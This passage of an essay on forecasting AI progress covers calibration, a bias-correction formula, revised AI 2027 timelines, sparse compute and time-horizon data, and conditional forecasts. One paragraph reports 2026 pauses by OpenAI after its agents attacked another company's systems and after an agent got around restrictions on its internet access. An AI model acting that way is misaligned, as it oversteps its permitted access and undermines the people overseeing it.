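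Carlini published that verdict in February 2025, before anyone could grade the answers, but disagreement alone can reveal overconfidence. If half of a group gives 90% intervals that end below 10 and the other half gives 90% intervals that start above 20, at least half of the intervals must be wrong, when only a tenth should be. The disagreement doesn't show which half is wrong, or whether people who agree are any better calibrated.

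Forecasters are often overconfident, but the degree varies, so they can't all correct for it by the same amount. By Alexander's count in 2023, the 90% intervals in the 2016 expert survey had failed only once, on Angry Birds, though many of them reached far into the future and had had little chance to fail. The 80% intervals in the AI Digest survey for 2025 also held up well.

The same is true of underestimating progress. In explaining his forecasts for 2023, Steinhardt wrote that his earlier ones had been too low and that he should perhaps adjust upwards. A larger upward adjustment would have helped his MMLU forecast but hurt his MATH forecast, which was already slightly too high.

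A simple formula shows how far to go. Let b be the typical size of a forecaster's lasting bias, s the typical size of her chance errors, and n the number of independent forecasts she has checked. If she has no other reason to think she is biased in one direction, her best correction is

average miss × b² / (b² + s²/n)

Suppose a forecaster expects her consistent bias to be around 5 points, in either direction, and the random error in any one forecast to be around 10. If one forecast was 10 points too low, she should raise the next by 2 points. If four independent forecasts were too low by an average of 10 points, she should raise it by 5. She should count misses with the same cause as one miss.

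Corrections to a forecast can quickly go out of date, as they did for *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that progress in 2025 had run at 65% of its predicted pace. It calculated that if that pace continued, the scenario's takeoff, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Yet FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that two of the scenario's authors moved their own dates earlier again in the first months of 2026. They were reasonable to change their minds as evidence arrived, but a forecaster who copied each adjustment would have been reacting to a few months of data.

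### How little data there is

Better habits can't fully make up for poor measurements. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build a forecast from public records but audited the records instead. He collected data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, so anyone relating computing power to the length of tasks has just seven data points.

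Which data are missing depends largely on whether a system is closed or open-weight. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the models themselves private, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. A trend fitted to the systems with both figures therefore mostly reflects which companies published what, and when.

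A forecaster who combines results from two versions of a benchmark without adjusting for their different scales could also mistake a change of test for faster progress. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its older and newer sets of tasks. Each doubling in time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a 16-fold gap between two systems would become about a 28-fold gap. Seven systems are too few to measure the difference between the scales precisely, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

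He also found that 73% of the quantitative results in his record came from METR. That share partly reflects his own choices, since he picked systems for a comparison that needed METR's data, and the sample isn't a complete list of releases. But he is right to warn about it, because the 52 METR results share one set of tasks and one scoring method. They therefore don't confirm each other independently, and a flaw in the method would affect them all.

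Costa wants forecasters to state which version of a benchmark they mean, which tools and how much computing power the system may use, how many systems support the trend, and how they will score the forecast if the test changes. Much of this would have helped in the contests described earlier. The MATH question needed a rule about calculators, because some competition problems become easy for a program that can try a thousand possible answers.

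### Does the forecast assume full speed?

In 2026 forecasters also had to account for deliberate pauses by laboratories. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September it announced a wider pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. A forecast of the best score at the end of the year could now be wrong because a company decided to wait, even if the forecaster had judged the technology correctly.

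Short pauses matter little over a year. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause loses about an eighth of a doubling, which leaves the horizon 8% shorter than it would have been. A six-month pause would lose one and a half doublings and leave the horizon at about a third of what it would have been. Even that assumes every leading laboratory stops, since any of them can set a benchmark record.

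Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different policies, because a bare probability doesn't tell a government what its choices would affect. Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 70% chance of reaching some score by December if development continues at full speed and a 40% chance if there is a long pause. If she thinks a long pause has a 30% chance, her overall forecast is

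0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

Publishing all three probabilities lets readers replace her view of the pause with their own. It also makes the forecast easier to grade. If a long pause happens and the score stays low, her full-speed forecast hasn't been tested, so it shouldn't count as a miss.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, though. OpenAI paused because its models had become capable enough to do damage, so a year with a long pause may also be a year in which AI advanced unusually fast before it. A forecaster could reasonably expect higher scores in that year than in one without a pause, even if she is sure that pausing slows progress. To forecast the effect of the pause itself, she has to compare the same year with and without the pause, starting from the same models on the day of the decision.
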